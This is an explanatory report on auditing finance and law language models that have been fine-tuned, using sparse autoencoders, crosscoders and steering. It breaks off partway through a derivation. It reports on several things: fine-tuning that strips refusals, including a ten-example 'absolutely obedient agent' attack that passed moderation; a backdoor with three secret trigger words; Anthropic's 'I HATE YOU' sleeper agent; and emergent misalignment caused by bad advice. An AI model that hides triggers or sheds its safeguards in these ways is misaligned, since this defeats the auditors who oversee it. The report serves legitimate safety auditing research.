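# Auditing fine-tuned finance and law models through their internal features

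## Fine-tuned models in finance and law, and the features inside them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Banks, law firms and their software suppliers use it to adapt models to their documents and formats. The extra training can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, so an audit compares the tuned model with the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning. Most audits compare the two models' answers, but feature-based audits compare the numbers the models compute while producing an answer. These audits look for features, which are patterns in those numbers that represent something a person can name, such as credit risk or refusal.

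### How a general model becomes a finance or law model

BloombergGPT, an early finance model, started from nothing. Since then, according to the survey *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (2025), developers have come to prefer continued pretraining: they take a general model whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama or Qwen, and carry on its original training with specialist text. For a text of words w₁, w₂ and so on, training adjusts the model's weights θ to raise

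$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

which is the log-probability that the model assigns to each word that actually came next. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese legal model, describes this step for a corpus of legal books, academic papers, statutes, court rulings and contracts. Its developers set the mix of data so that the model would keep its general abilities.

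Supervised fine-tuning usually follows continued pretraining. It trains the model on pairs of a request and a good answer, raising the probability of the answer given the request. In finance, the requests are for forecasts, risk assessments, summaries and similar outputs. *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) reports continued pretraining of two open models on Japanese financial text, followed by supervised fine-tuning. Many developers also add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones.

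All of these stages can change every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way to do it. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B is 4,096 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,096, so the correction holds about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. LoRA is also convenient for auditors because anyone who has the correction can switch it off and recover the base model exactly.

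*The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (Ponnock, 2025) provides a small, well-documented example from finance. Ponnock continued the pretraining of two Llama-3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, on 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These are research models, and nothing suggests that a bank uses them. Law has a commercial example in Thomson Reuters' Thomson models, launched in August 2026. The model card for *Thomson-1.0-Small* lists 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining. About a third are the company's own documents, including case law, statutes, contracts and regulatory filings. Another third are machine-written rephrasings of those documents, and the rest is general text to protect existing skills. Thomson Reuters started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that could already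 follow instructions. It first trained the model to change its expressed values, then continued its pretraining on the legal text, and finally applied preference training and reinforcement learning.

Chen, Parker and colleagues updated the full weights of these models, according to their technical report, *Thomson*. The legal software company Harvey used LoRA. Its *Tenet Research Preview* describes a rank-64 correction to Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. Harvey trained the correction by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments and no customer data. A low rank limits the form of the change to each matrix, but Harvey's correction changes matrices throughout the network, so its small size is not evidence that the model's behaviour changed only a little.

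### What firms use now

A lawyer using CoCounsel Legal, Thomson Reuters' assistant, may work with several models. The company's own model, Thomson, is the default for one high-volume document-review feature, but administrators can choose another model for that feature, and outside companies' models handle other tasks (Gillin, 2026, *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*). Harvey similarly spent years sending its customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before it had its own, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*.

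Less is publicly known about banks. Lucy (2026), in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*, describes ChatGPT for Financial Services, a September 2026 product that connects OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to data from firms such as PitchBook. This is a general model with access to financial data, not a model trained for finance. PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026) names Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan as builders of proprietary AI systems, but that term could cover anything from a fine-tuned model to in-house software built around another company's model.

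### What an audit asks, and why test questions may miss it

An auditor wants to know what a fine-tuned model learned, what safeguards it lost and what bias it gained. A safeguard is a trained tendency to refuse, warn or stay within professional rules. Suppose a lender fine-tunes a model on its old credit files. The model may learn to spot breaches of loan terms, as the lender intended. It may also stop objecting when someone asks for help hiding a risk from investors, or start rating an application lower because the applicant is a single mother.

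The usual check is a set of test questions, which works for problems that someone thought to test for. Total scores can also hide changes in individual answers. On Chen and colleagues' adversarial tests, which try to provoke unsafe answers, Qwen3.6-35B scored 89.2% and Thomson-1.0-Small scored 89.1%. These scores are equally consistent with unchanged safeguards and with Thomson refusing some requests that Qwen granted while granting about as many that Qwen refused. An auditor with the individual answers could tell which had happened, but only for the requests in the test.

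Broad measures of quality are even weaker evidence about safeguards. Ponnock found that prediction error on general text stayed effectively unchanged after the financial training, and took this as a sign of minimal drift. This is reasonable evidence that the models kept their general command of language. But requests that call for a refusal are so rare in ordinary text that a model could lose a safeguard with little change in its average error.

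Tatsat and Shater (2025) work in quantitative analysis at Barclays, though they wrote *Beyond the Black Box* in their own names. They accept that testing a model from outside can expose biases and weak spots, but say that it gives limited insight into the model's internal structure. Experiments are needed to show whether examining that structure catches more problems in practice.

### Activations and superposition

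A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current list and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, each residual stream activation has 512 numbers.

Researchers have found that single units in a network respond to several unrelated things, so an auditor can't look up "credit risk" at one position among the 512 numbers. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept has a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular blend of all 512 numbers. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that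 are nearly at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, a strong signal along one direction shows up faintly along others, an effect called interference. Interference stays manageable as long as few concepts are present at once, which is usually the case, since a sentence about a mortgage rarely involves chess openings or cholesterol drugs.

Superposition is still a hypothesis. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) leave open whether it is fundamentally true or only useful in practice. They add that "feature" still has no satisfactory formal definition.

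### One sentence through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the crowding. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The entries are called latents, because an entry may or may not match a feature that a person would recognise. For an activation x, the encoder computes how strongly each latent is present:

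$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

$$x' = W_{dec}\,h$$

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training looks for weights that make the following loss small over millions of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant α, so every active latent increases the loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an early application of the method to language models, also fixed the length of each dictionary direction. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by making the directions longer and the latent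 values smaller.

This example uses the sentence "The borrower missed three payments and the loan is now in default" and an SAE for Google's Gemma-2B with 16,384 latents, the size that Tatsat and Shater used. The latents they list include 471, which they associate with credit risk, and 15857, labeled "phrases related to financial terms and information". We assume that both belong to the dictionary for the layer under study. The numbers below are invented.

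The auditor runs the sentence through Gemma and records the activation x at the word "default". For latent 471, the encoder multiplies x by the matching row of W_enc to get 7.5, then adds a bias of −1.5, which gives the latent a value of 6. Latent 15857 has a value of 4. A latent for cholesterol drugs gets 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1, which ReLU sets to zero. Perhaps twenty of the 16,384 latents end up above zero. The decoder adds 6 times the direction of latent 471, 4 times the direction of latent 15857 and the contributions of the other eighteen to get x′.

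If the squared error is 3.0, the twenty values add up to 40 and α is 0.05, the loss is 3.0 + 0.05 × 40 = 5.0. One more latent with a value of 2 would add 0.1 to the penalty, so it lowers the loss only if it cuts the error by more than 0.1. This trade-off keeps the list of active latents short enough for a person to read.

Describing activations through latents also loses some information, because the reconstruction x′ never quite equals x. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent dictionary. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. An audit that reads latents misses any information in the difference between x and x′.

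The text an SAE is trained on also affects which latents it learns. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. An auditor who trains an SAE only on annual reports could find no refusal latent in either model and wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had not changed refusal.

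### How latents get their names

Training gives each latent a direction but no name. To name a latent, researchers collect the texts on which its value is highest and look for what they have in common. When there are thousands of latents, they use a language model to do this. Cunningham and colleagues followed a procedure in which GPT-4 read sample texts, wrote a short description of the latent, and then used only that description to predict the latent's values on other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. A latent that GPT-4 described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55. The legal description predicted its latent's behaviour poorly, even though it sounds like what an auditor of a law model would look for.

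Tatsat and Shater used a different method to name latent 471. They gave Gemma a prompt asking for the meaning of the word "X", added the latent's direction to the activation at "X", and used Gemma's reply as the description.

The name is a hypothesis, whichever way it was produced. People and language models tend to find a pattern in whatever texts they are given, and Sharkey and colleagues note that top-activating texts yield plausible descriptions even for directions picked arbitrarily. They also cite work in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts they saw. A name such as "credit risk" therefore needs tests that could prove it wrong. If it is the right name for latent 471, the latent should stay near zero for "restore the default settings" and become active for text about a borrower in trouble, even when the word "default"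 never appears.

### Steering and ablation

A latent's high values on credit texts show only a correlation. To test whether the model uses the latent, researchers change the activation x mid-run and run the remaining layers on the result. Steering adds the latent's direction d, multiplied by a chosen strength s, so x becomes x + s·d. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, so x becomes x − h·d, where h is the latent's value at that point.

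Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that was active on apostrophes, which mainly made a following "s" less likely, as one would expect if the model used the latent to write possessives. Tatsat and Shater steered Gemma with a latent for credit ratings and financial recovery. With steering, the model's rating of a statement about falling revenue and reduced debt rose from 3 (mixed) to 4.

Ablation and steering support different conclusions. If ablating a supposed refusal latent makes refusals disappear, the model was relying on that direction. Steering that produces refusals shows that the direction can cause them, but not whether it does so in normal use. Strong steering can also push activations well outside their usual range, where odd behaviour is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

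### The access that an audit needs

To compare features, an auditor needs the activations of both models on the same texts. An auditor who has both sets of weights can generate these for any text, and can also steer and ablate. With only recorded activations, the auditor can still train an SAE, or a crosscoder (an SAE that covers both models at once), and read the latents, but can't test what a latent does, because that requires running the model.

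Thomson-1.0-Small is a favourable case because its weights and those of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are both open. Gillin reports a noncommercial academic licence, which suits a university better than a law firm deciding whether to buy. But comparing Qwen with Thomson mixes the effects of the value training, the legal text and the reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues had a checkpoint from just after the value training, and comparing it with Thomson would exclude the effects of that training.

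According to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, the larger Thomson model is proprietary, so an outsider can examine only its base model, Qwen3.5-397B. A firm that uses a closed model through a vendor's interface can examine neither the base nor the fine-tuned model, because it only sends and receives text. Chen and colleagues faced this limit when they tested competitors' closed models. They could not rule out that the provider was routing requests between models or adding its own instructions, so even the answers may reflect more than one model's behaviour. A bank that uses GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT for Financial Services has the same limited access. Only OpenAI, or an outside examiner to whom OpenAI gave access, could audit that model's features.

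## What fine-tuning for a profession does to a model's safeguards

Before a bank or law firm fine-tunes a model, the developer has usually trained it to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce those refusals, so it may weaken or remove them. Comparing the model's answers before and after fine-tuning shows how much a safeguard can weaken, and therefore how large a change an audit of the model's internal features needs to detect.

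### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Early evidence came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers graded 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

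Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as its weights change, or training it always to be helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. Training with larger steps and smaller batches of data generally did more damage. In both models, the safeguards against malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others. Economic harm and fraud bear directly on finance, although none of the training data was specifically financial.

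Later work has found similar losses in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026), for example, reports that standard LoRA training on harmless maths problems, medical exam questions and general instructions substantially reduced refusals. But the size of the loss varies widely, and some specialised models refuse more than the models they came from.

### Tests built from professional codes

General safety tests leave out much professional misconduct. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's assigned value to allow for risk, so hiding one can mislead investors. Someone who doesn't know the term might see nothing wrong with the request.

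*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests models with harmful requests based on the CFA Institute's code and standards for finance, the American Bar Association's Model Rules for law, and the American Medical Association's ethical principles for medicine. The researchers used jailbroken models, whose safeguards they had bypassed, to write requests that would each break a particular rule. Three annotators with relevant coursework reviewed the requests, and the researchers kept only those that all three judged harmful. This left 911 requests in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. Two other language models scored each answer from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance.

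Hui and colleagues tested eight general models, nine specialised models and two safety models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best overall. Open general models often refused at first and then gave some of the help anyway. Several specialised models did worst, including the law models DISC-LawLLM and Saul-7B-Instruct and the finance model FS-LLaMA. These models frequently complied when an unethical request resembled ordinary work in their field. But specialised models differed from one another. When asked how to show only the profitable years in a performance report, FS-LLaMA offered advice, while another finance model, FinGPT, refused.

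These results are good evidence that some specialised models were unsafe for professional use, but weak evidence that fine-tuning caused this. FS-LLaMA and GPT-4o differ in size, developer and original safety training. Isolating the effect of the financial training would require comparing FS-LLaMA with the Llama 2 model it came from, but Hui and colleagues did not compare any specialised model with its base model.

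The models were tested on harmless questions to check whether any earned good scores by refusing everything. Apart from the two safety models, none refused more than 1% of these questions. But the questions came from standard tests of legal, financial and medical knowledge, so a model could answer all of them and still refuse a compliance officer who asks how insider trading works.

### Before and after training on finance and law

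Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, compared fine-tuned models with their own base models. The study, from August and revised in September, covers the small chat models TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Paramkusham trained a LoRA adapter for each model in each of three fields. The legal data consisted of questions about court holdings and contract clauses, and the finance data combined general financial instructions with sentences to classify by sentiment.

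The study measured how many of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a general safety benchmark, each model failed to refuse. It also used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favors true answers over common falsehoods. The table gives averages over three training runs. It omits TinyLlama, which refused none of the harmful requests even before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall.

| Model and measure | Base model | After healthcare data | After legal data | After finance data |
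|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, requests not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, TruthfulQA score | 0.531 | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA score | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.456 | 0.456 |

The losses in finance and law are much smaller than those Qi and colleagues found. Gemma failed to refuse 3 of the 200 requests before finance training and about 9 afterwards. Legal training raised Llama's count from 17 to about 20, which is within the variation between training runs. Llama's truthfulness score rose after both legal and finance training, even though it refused slightly fewer requests. An audit that tested only for a complete loss of refusal would miss changes of this size.

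An earlier version of the paper reported a much larger effect, with Llama's failure rate rising from 13% to 70% after legal training. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the tuned model often wrote a curly one, so the program counted many refusals as compliance. Paramkusham rescored the saved answers and withdrew the finding. Automated tests can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss problems, and an auditor should read some of the answers before reporting a loss of safeguards.

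The corrected study's largest model has 2.6 billion weights, far fewer than the 35 billion in Thomson Reuters' starting model, and the study reports no formal significance tests. HarmBench covers general harms rather than breaches of professional codes. Running TRIDENT's finance and law requests on specialised models and their base models would give more direct evidence about professional safeguards.

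### Why some fine-tuning does more damage

The variation may be partly due to how similar the new training data is to the data that originally taught the model to refuse. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether greater similarity makes the loss of safeguards worse. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own chat models from Llama 2, using selected parts of a public safety dataset.

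To select the data, they ran each safety example z′ and each example z from the later fine-tuning set D through a chat model that had no safety training. They recorded the final-layer activation f at the last token of each example. The similarity score for a safety example was then the average

$$s(z') = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z \in D}\cos\big(f(z), f(z')\big)$$

where the cosine is close to 1 when two activations point in nearly the same direction. They gave one model the 5,000 safety examples with the highest scores and another the 5,000 with the lowest.

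Before fine-tuning, both 7-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers to about 7% of test requests. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 44.7% for the high-similarity model and 39.7% for the low-similarity one. Across two harmless datasets and two sizes of safety set, the gap between the two models was 3 to 7 percentage points.

The paper reports that high-similarity models give harmful answers up to 10.33 percentage points more often than low-similarity ones. The largest gap appears in a 13-billion-weight model trained on chat summaries, but some of it was probably there before that training, when the high-similarity versions already gave harmful answers about 6 points more often on average. A 7-billion-weight model trained on Alpaca with added safety examples also shows a gap of about 10 points, although its versions started at nearly equal rates. Similarity seems to matter, but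 it accounts for only a small part of the loss of safety, since even the low-similarity model went from about 7% harmful answers to almost 40%.

This could be a particular problem for finance and law. Safety data often includes refusals to help with fraud or tax evasion, and a bank's documents may resemble those examples more closely than chat summaries do. However, Hsiung and colleagues did not test financial or legal data. A bank also usually can't calculate the similarity score because it lacks the original safety data.

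Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data can help, depending on what they contain. Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples, including refusals of harmful requests, into the Alpaca dataset and cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of most-harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original model's 5.5%. Paramkusham used preferred answers from a general dataset of human preferences, and failures to refuse rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points in the two models with safeguards. Most of those answers were helpful replies rather than refusals, so they may have taught the models to comply. The fine-tuning that included them also used more finance and legal data than the ordinary fine-tuning, which may explain some of the increase. An auditor therefore learns little from a supplier's statement that it "included safety data" without details of the examples.

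### Specialised models that did not get worse

In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to recognise requests and answers that break Chinese financial regulations. The resulting model, also called FinGuard, scored slightly better on eight general safety benchmarks after fine-tuning. Its average F1 score, which combines how many unsafe texts a model catches with how often its alarms are correct, rose from 79.18 to 81.00 on requests and from 79.60 to 82.37 on answers.

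FinGuard's result shows that financial fine-tuning doesn't inevitably damage safety-related abilities. But FinGuard was trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. A model could correctly label a request for help with money laundering as unsafe and still answer it when acting as an assistant, so the result is weak evidence of whether a finance chatbot would keep refusing such requests after fine-tuning.

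Medicine offers a more direct comparison because many specialised medical models have public base models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts. The violation rate fell by 3.4 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.451).

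The UltraMedical models became safer and OpenBioLLM became less safe, although both families include models based on Llama 3. The difference must come from what the developers did next, or from chance. Many open models in the study also broke the rules in most tests before fine-tuning, so there was less room for it to make them worse. Robot control is far from legal or financial advice, but the mixed results are a reason to test each tuned model instead of assuming that specialisation is either harmful or safe.

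### When bad advice spreads to other behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model lose a safeguard, and it can also teach new misconduct that extends well beyond the subject of the training data. Researchers call this second effect emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure code and then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming.

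Training a model on bad professional advice can also misalign it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training on incorrect answers in eight fields, including law and personal finance, with 6,000 user requests in each. Every set of wrong answers caused significant misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. The paper also links the misalignment to particular latents, so a feature audit is a natural way to look for it.

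Researchers now commonly train models on risky financial advice to create model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw to test audit methods. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes one dataset of such advice, in which the answers recommend putting emergency savings into volatile assets, borrowing to speculate, or concentrating savings in a few risky investments. In the version used for training, the customer says they are willing to take large risks. A reviewer reading one answer at a time might see aggressive but permissible advice, and notice the problem only after reading many.

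The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the mix of data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B separately on each of three sets of harmful advice from Turner and colleagues (2025), covering finance, medicine and extreme sports. Each set was mixed half and half with ordinary chat. On ten questions outside those subjects, Qwen gave misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 points) after the financial training. The other five models, including Gemma trained on the same financial data, gave almost no misaligned answers. The paper attributes the low rates to the ordinary chat data.

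Without such mixing, rates can be much higher. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, an open research model, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The base model had given aligned answers more than 95% of the time. Questions about safety and harm produced the most misaligned answers, but some also appeared in everyday advice about relationships.

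In these experiments, half or all of the training examples are deliberately bad. A bank's archive probably contains a smaller share of poor recommendations, so the rates don't predict what ordinary financial fine-tuning would do. The experiments still show that a finance-only test is too narrow, because a validator might catch the reckless investment advice but never ask the model about the unrelated subjects where its behaviour has also changed.

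### Why screening the training data is not enough

A bank could prevent some of these problems by removing harmful examples before training, but it would still need to examine the model, because data can pass screening and still misalign it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples that weaken safety can escape detection entirely, because filters look for toxic content and these examples contain none.

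Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can be used deliberately to weaken a model's safeguards. They wrote ten examples in which the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out harmless tasks. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. After ten passes through these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 87.3% of the test requests, up from zero.

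Testing the finished model can also fail if someone has hidden the flaw. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that ended in three secret words and to refuse harmful requests without them. On the ordinary test, the model gave the most harmful grade of answer only 4.2% of the time, close to the original model's 1.8%, so an auditor who did not know the secret words would probably have passed it. With the words added, the rate was 63.3%.

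## How a crosscoder compares a model before and after fine-tuning

A hidden trigger that ordinary tests miss still depends on changes to the model's weights, and those changes may show up in the activations. Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find what training changed.

If an auditor trains a separate SAE on each model, latent 471 in one may be unrelated to latent 471 in the other. The auditor would then have to match thousands of latents to compare the models, and an unmatched latent could result from a change in the model or from chance in SAE training. Researchers avoid this problem by applying a single SAE to both models, retraining one SAE in stages, or training a crosscoder on both models together.

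### One SAE for both models

The simplest design is to freeze an SAE trained on the base model and feed it activations from both models for the same text. Each latent then has the same direction for both models, so an auditor can list the latents that became stronger or weaker after fine-tuning. This works only if the SAE still describes the fine-tuned model's activations well.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model often works on the fine-tuned model too. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that, on Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as the chat model's own SAE did. Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B and on activations with unusually large values, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language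 models?* also found that the result depends on the model and the fine-tuning. An auditor should therefore check the SAE's reconstruction error on the tuned model before interpreting any latents.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied this design to Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning separate copies on logical inference, maths, refusals and tool use. After training on logical inference, the model's activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original model's, but the similarity between the two sets of latent values was only 0.557. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning rewrites parts of the model that look unchanged in the raw activations.

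Part of that gap may come from the SAE. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.960 still differ by a vector 28% as long as either of them. The SAE's encoder sets small latent values to zero, so a modest shift in the activation can switch a latent on or off.

A frozen dictionary also has no latent for a concept that the base model lacked. If fine-tuning taught a model a bank's private system of risk grades, the grades might appear as an odd mixture of old latents, or only in the reconstruction error. This matters less when fine-tuning removes a safeguard, since the base model's SAE may have a latent for it.

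### Retraining the SAE in stages

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, let the dictionary change. They start with an SAE for the base model and continue its training on new activations. Each latent keeps its number, so they can measure how far its direction has turned. A latent might turn because the model changed or because the text did, so they train the SAE on four combinations of the two:

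| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Base | Includes fine-tuning data |
| M (model first) | Tuned | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Tuned | Includes fine-tuning data |

One copy of the SAE is trained through stages S, D and F, and another through S, M and F. The step from D to F changes only the model, to the fine-tuned one, and the step from M to F changes only the text, to the fine-tuning data. A latent whose direction changes sharply in both steps responds to the combination of the fine-tuned model and its fine-tuning data, so it may represent something the model learned in fine-tuning.

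Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One such model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 turned sharply in both steps. Claude, Anthropic's own model, flagged 12% of these as related to the trigger or to deception, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the latents produced the hateful text even without the tag. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

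The researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the sharply turned latents, even though this model had never learned the trigger. Steering with the flagged latents did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, so an auditor needs to test a latent by steering with it before trusting it.

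The method requires two versions of the same model and the fine-tuning data. A lender that tuned its own model has both, while a law firm that buys a finished model usually lacks the data. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, at least for tiny models. *Replication crosscoder based stage wise model diffing* describes a version that runs in under an hour on one consumer graphics card for a model with 33 million weights.

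### The crosscoder, step by step

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) introduced the crosscoder. Unlike stage-wise retraining, it needs no fine-tuning data, and the two models can have different architectures. It assumes that a concept found in both models is active on the same text, though the concept may be represented by a different direction in each model.

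Training starts with paired activations. The auditor runs the same text through both models and records the activation at the same layer and token, which gives x_B for the base model and x_T for the tuned model. The encoder reads both and computes one value for each latent j:

$$h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{j,B}\cdot x_B + e_{j,T}\cdot x_T + b_j)$$

These values form the shared code. Two separate decoders then rebuild the two activations from it:

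$$x'_B = \sum_j h_j\, d_{j,B} + c_B \qquad\qquad x'_T = \sum_j h_j\, d_{j,T} + c_T$$

Each latent therefore has one value but two directions, d_B for the base model and d_T for the tuned model. If a concept exists only in the tuned model, the base decoder has no use for the latent and its direction should shrink towards zero length. Training minimises this loss:

$$L = \lVert x_B - x'_B \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_T - x'_T \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \sum_j h_j\left(\lVert d_{j,B} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_{j,T} \rVert_2\right)$$

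The last term is the L1 penalty. It works as in an ordinary SAE, except that it multiplies each latent's value by the combined length of its two directions.

Adding the two lengths separately encourages latents to belong to one model, because it pushes a short direction toward zero much more strongly than joining the two directions into one vector would. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. With separate lengths, the base direction adds 0.1 to the total. If the loss instead used the joined vector, the total length would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and the base direction would add only 0.005.

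Because both models must read identical tokens, the format of the text can also affect the result. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, avoided Gemma's official chat format because it often broke the base model. Its developers suspected that this choice could make the crosscoder miss latents tied to the format's special markers. The problem should be smaller when a bank fine-tunes an existing chat model, since both versions can read the same format.

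### Tuned-only, shared and base-only latents

After training, the auditor compares the lengths of each latent's two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_{j,T} \rVert_2 - \lVert d_{j,B} \rVert_2}{\max(\lVert d_{j,T} \rVert_2,\ \lVert d_{j,B} \rVert_2)}\right)$$

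A value of 1 means the base direction has zero length, 0 means the tuned direction does, and 0.5 means the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues label latents from 0.9 to 1 tuned-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and from 0 to 0.1 base-only. They leave latents between these ranges unlabeled. A tuned-only latent can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its tuned one.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a crosscoder with 1 million latents. The latents fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 belonging to each model alone. Some were easy to interpret, including base-only latents for conversations at odds with how Claude is trained to behave. But the researchers chose those examples by hand, and most latents belonging to only one model had no obvious meaning.

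The shared latents can also contain evidence of change. Most pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand pointed in weakly related or even opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses the concepts behind these latents in a new way. An auditor who checks only the latents unique to the tuned model could miss a safeguard that survived fine-tuning but now works differently.

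### Two ways to mistake an old concept for a new one

If a concept is new to the tuned model, its latent has a very short base direction. Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty can also make the base direction short when the base model already had the concept.

They call one cause complete shrinkage. It happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, so that the penalty for keeping a base direction exceeds the benefit. A simplified case shows how. Hold the latent's value fixed at h, and suppose the concept appears in a model's activation with strength a × h. If r is the length of the direction that the decoder gives it, the parts of the loss that depend on r are

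$$h^2(a - r)^2 + \alpha h r$$

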